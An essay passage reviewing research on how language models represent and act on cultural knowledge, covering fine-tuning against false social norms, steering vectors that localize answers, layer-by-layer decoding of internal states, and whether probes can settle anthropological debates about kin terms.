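Further training widened the gap between what the models knew and how they acted. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned one version of each model on good advice for named countries, and another on a mixture that also included corrections of false norms. With only the country in the prompt, the two versions of Llama did almost equally well, at 70.4% and 70.1%. After a false statement, the first gave suitable advice 5.7% of the time and the second 85.4%. An anthropologist who had only asked them about customs would have had little reason to expect this difference. The second version also followed true norms less often than the original model, at 86.9% compared with 93.3%.

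All three models are small by current standards, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may resist false norms more often.

### Green pumpkins and steering

Many users write in their own language without naming their country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, tested whether the language alone is enough to get a locally correct answer. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, and Japanese people often call them green even when speaking English. But GPT-4o answered orange even when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered green when the question mentioned Japan.

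The researchers asked seven models questions that had both an American answer and a local one, such as which of two names is more common "here". They compared English questions that began with a sentence like "I live in Turkey" with questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali that didn't mention a location. The models usually gave the local answer more often when the prompt named the country, in most cases by over 10 percentage points. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya, a small multilingual model, on the Bengali questions.

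Poor Bengali can't be the main cause of this gap, though it would produce a similar one however much a model knew about Bangladesh. Adding one local word to the Bengali question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly shrank the gap. Some questions were also unclear. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when nothing indicated where "here" was, which seems sensible.

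Naming the country had a cost. When the models wrote short stories, the ones with a named country were more alike, and a language model that served as judge found them more stereotyped. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore tried steering, which changes the internal state directly. They averaged Gemma's states on prompts that included a sentence like "I live in Turkey", subtracted the average for the same prompts without it, and added the difference to the state while the model answered a new question:

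$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{with country}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}})$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the push. The table shows the share of local answers on three sets of questions. The vector in the third column came only from questions about names.

| Questions | No country given | Steered with names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| names | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
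| cities | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| general cultural questions | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

A vector made from names also changed the answers about cities, so it must carry something more general than a list of names. It might only have steered the model away from American answers, because every question had one American option. The researchers checked this with questions whose options all came from different cultures, and steering helped there too. The steered stories were nearly as varied as those written without a country. But steering did little for the general cultural questions, which are the closest of the three types to social norms.

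Values may be harder to steer one at a time. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) used scenarios because models often answer direct questions about values by saying that they have no personal beliefs. It reports that some models were easy to steer and others were not, and that shifting a model on one cultural dimension also shifted it on others. These links resembled correlations in human surveys, which a model trained on human writing could hardly avoid learning. They make it difficult to change one norm without changing others.

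### Reading a model layer by layer

Probes and steering vectors only find what the researcher looks for. *CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used a more open-ended method, in which a second language model learns to describe the first model's internal states in words. The researchers copied the first model's state at each layer, gave it to the second model and asked, "What is the assistant thinking about?"

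When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to name a common snack at South Korean shopping malls, the decoder's descriptions of the first few layers were about time and infinity, and the researchers labelled them as junk. The descriptions referred to a snack at layer 8, a Japanese snack at layers 10 to 14, and Korean snacks at layer 18. Hotteok, the sweet pancake that Llama gave as its answer, appeared at layer 22. Across ten cultures and three small models, the topic usually appeared first, then the culture, then the answer. On one set of questions, the right culture first appeared in Llama around layer 13 for China and the United States, and around layer 22 for Algeria.

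Yu and colleagues report that each model tends to pass through a default culture before reaching the right one. The default was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma. Arif and colleagues studied the same version of Llama and concluded that its default was the United States. The two results may be compatible, because the first study named a country in its questions and the second examined prompts that named none. But the decoder is itself a language model, and it may say "Japan" when the state it is describing is unclear. When it was given states from science questions instead, its descriptions matched the cultural answers less well. This shows that the decoder responds to the state it receives, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward Japan.

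The conclusions also depended on what was measured. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same project, called the method Culturescope and scored how far a model's picture of one culture merged with its picture of others. It found that cultures with little text online were less susceptible to this merging, probably because the models knew so little about them. The later version found more confusion for less-represented cultures. Neither version refutes the other, because they measured different things, but reading only one would give a different idea of which cultures models misrepresent than reading only the other.

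### Whether this settles psychological reality

Linear probes of a model's internal states can fit several competing analyses of kin terms, so they may not provide the independent evidence that anthropologists lacked in their dispute over those terms. Suppose a model has a different state for each of the Hindi words *tau* (father's elder brother), *chacha* (father's younger brother) and *mama* (mother's brother), and picture the three states as the corners of a triangle. A linear probe draws a straight line, which can separate any corner from the other two. Probes for "mother's side", "father's elder brother" and "father's younger brother" will therefore all succeed, so their success can't show which analysis of the three words is correct.

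Information that a probe can find may also have no effect on the answer. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that knowledge of mythology was readable in the internal states of 18 open models but suppressed in their output. The fine-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen provide a clearer case. After training on good advice alone, their internal states separated true norms from false ones slightly better than before, with Llama's score rising from 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in its written answers, Llama's resistance to false norms fell from 17% to 6%.

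Interventions can also help decide between rival analyses when those analyses predict different results. A researcher could find the change in the model's internal state that switches its answer from *chacha* to *tau*, and apply it when the model is about to name a mother's younger brother. If the change means "older", the answer should remain *mama*, which doesn't depend on age. If it means "father's elder brother", the answer should become *tau*. Harris accepted only successful prediction as a measure of psychological reality, so he would have no reason to object to this test, which checks what the two analyses predict in a new case.

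The result would still depend on the researcher's choices. A strong enough push might produce *tau* whatever the change means, and it might put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Different models may also organise the same knowledge differently. In Llama, blocking eight of the small components that carry out attention was nearly as effective as blocking all 128 in the middle layers. In Gemma, blocking the eight most important ones had a much weaker effect. Interventions can therefore rule out some analyses, but several may remain, and which ones remain may differ between models.

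The same approach could test whether an elicited norm about presents guides what a model does. The researcher would ask the model about Indonesian hosts, find the change in its internal state that switches the answer from "open it now" to "open it later", and apply that change while the model plans a birthday party in an unnamed country. If the plan now leaves the presents wrapped until the guests have gone, and the food, names and music stay the same, the model is using something like the norm it stated. If the guests now have Indonesian names too, the change has shifted the whole setting to Indonesia, and the result shows little about the norm.
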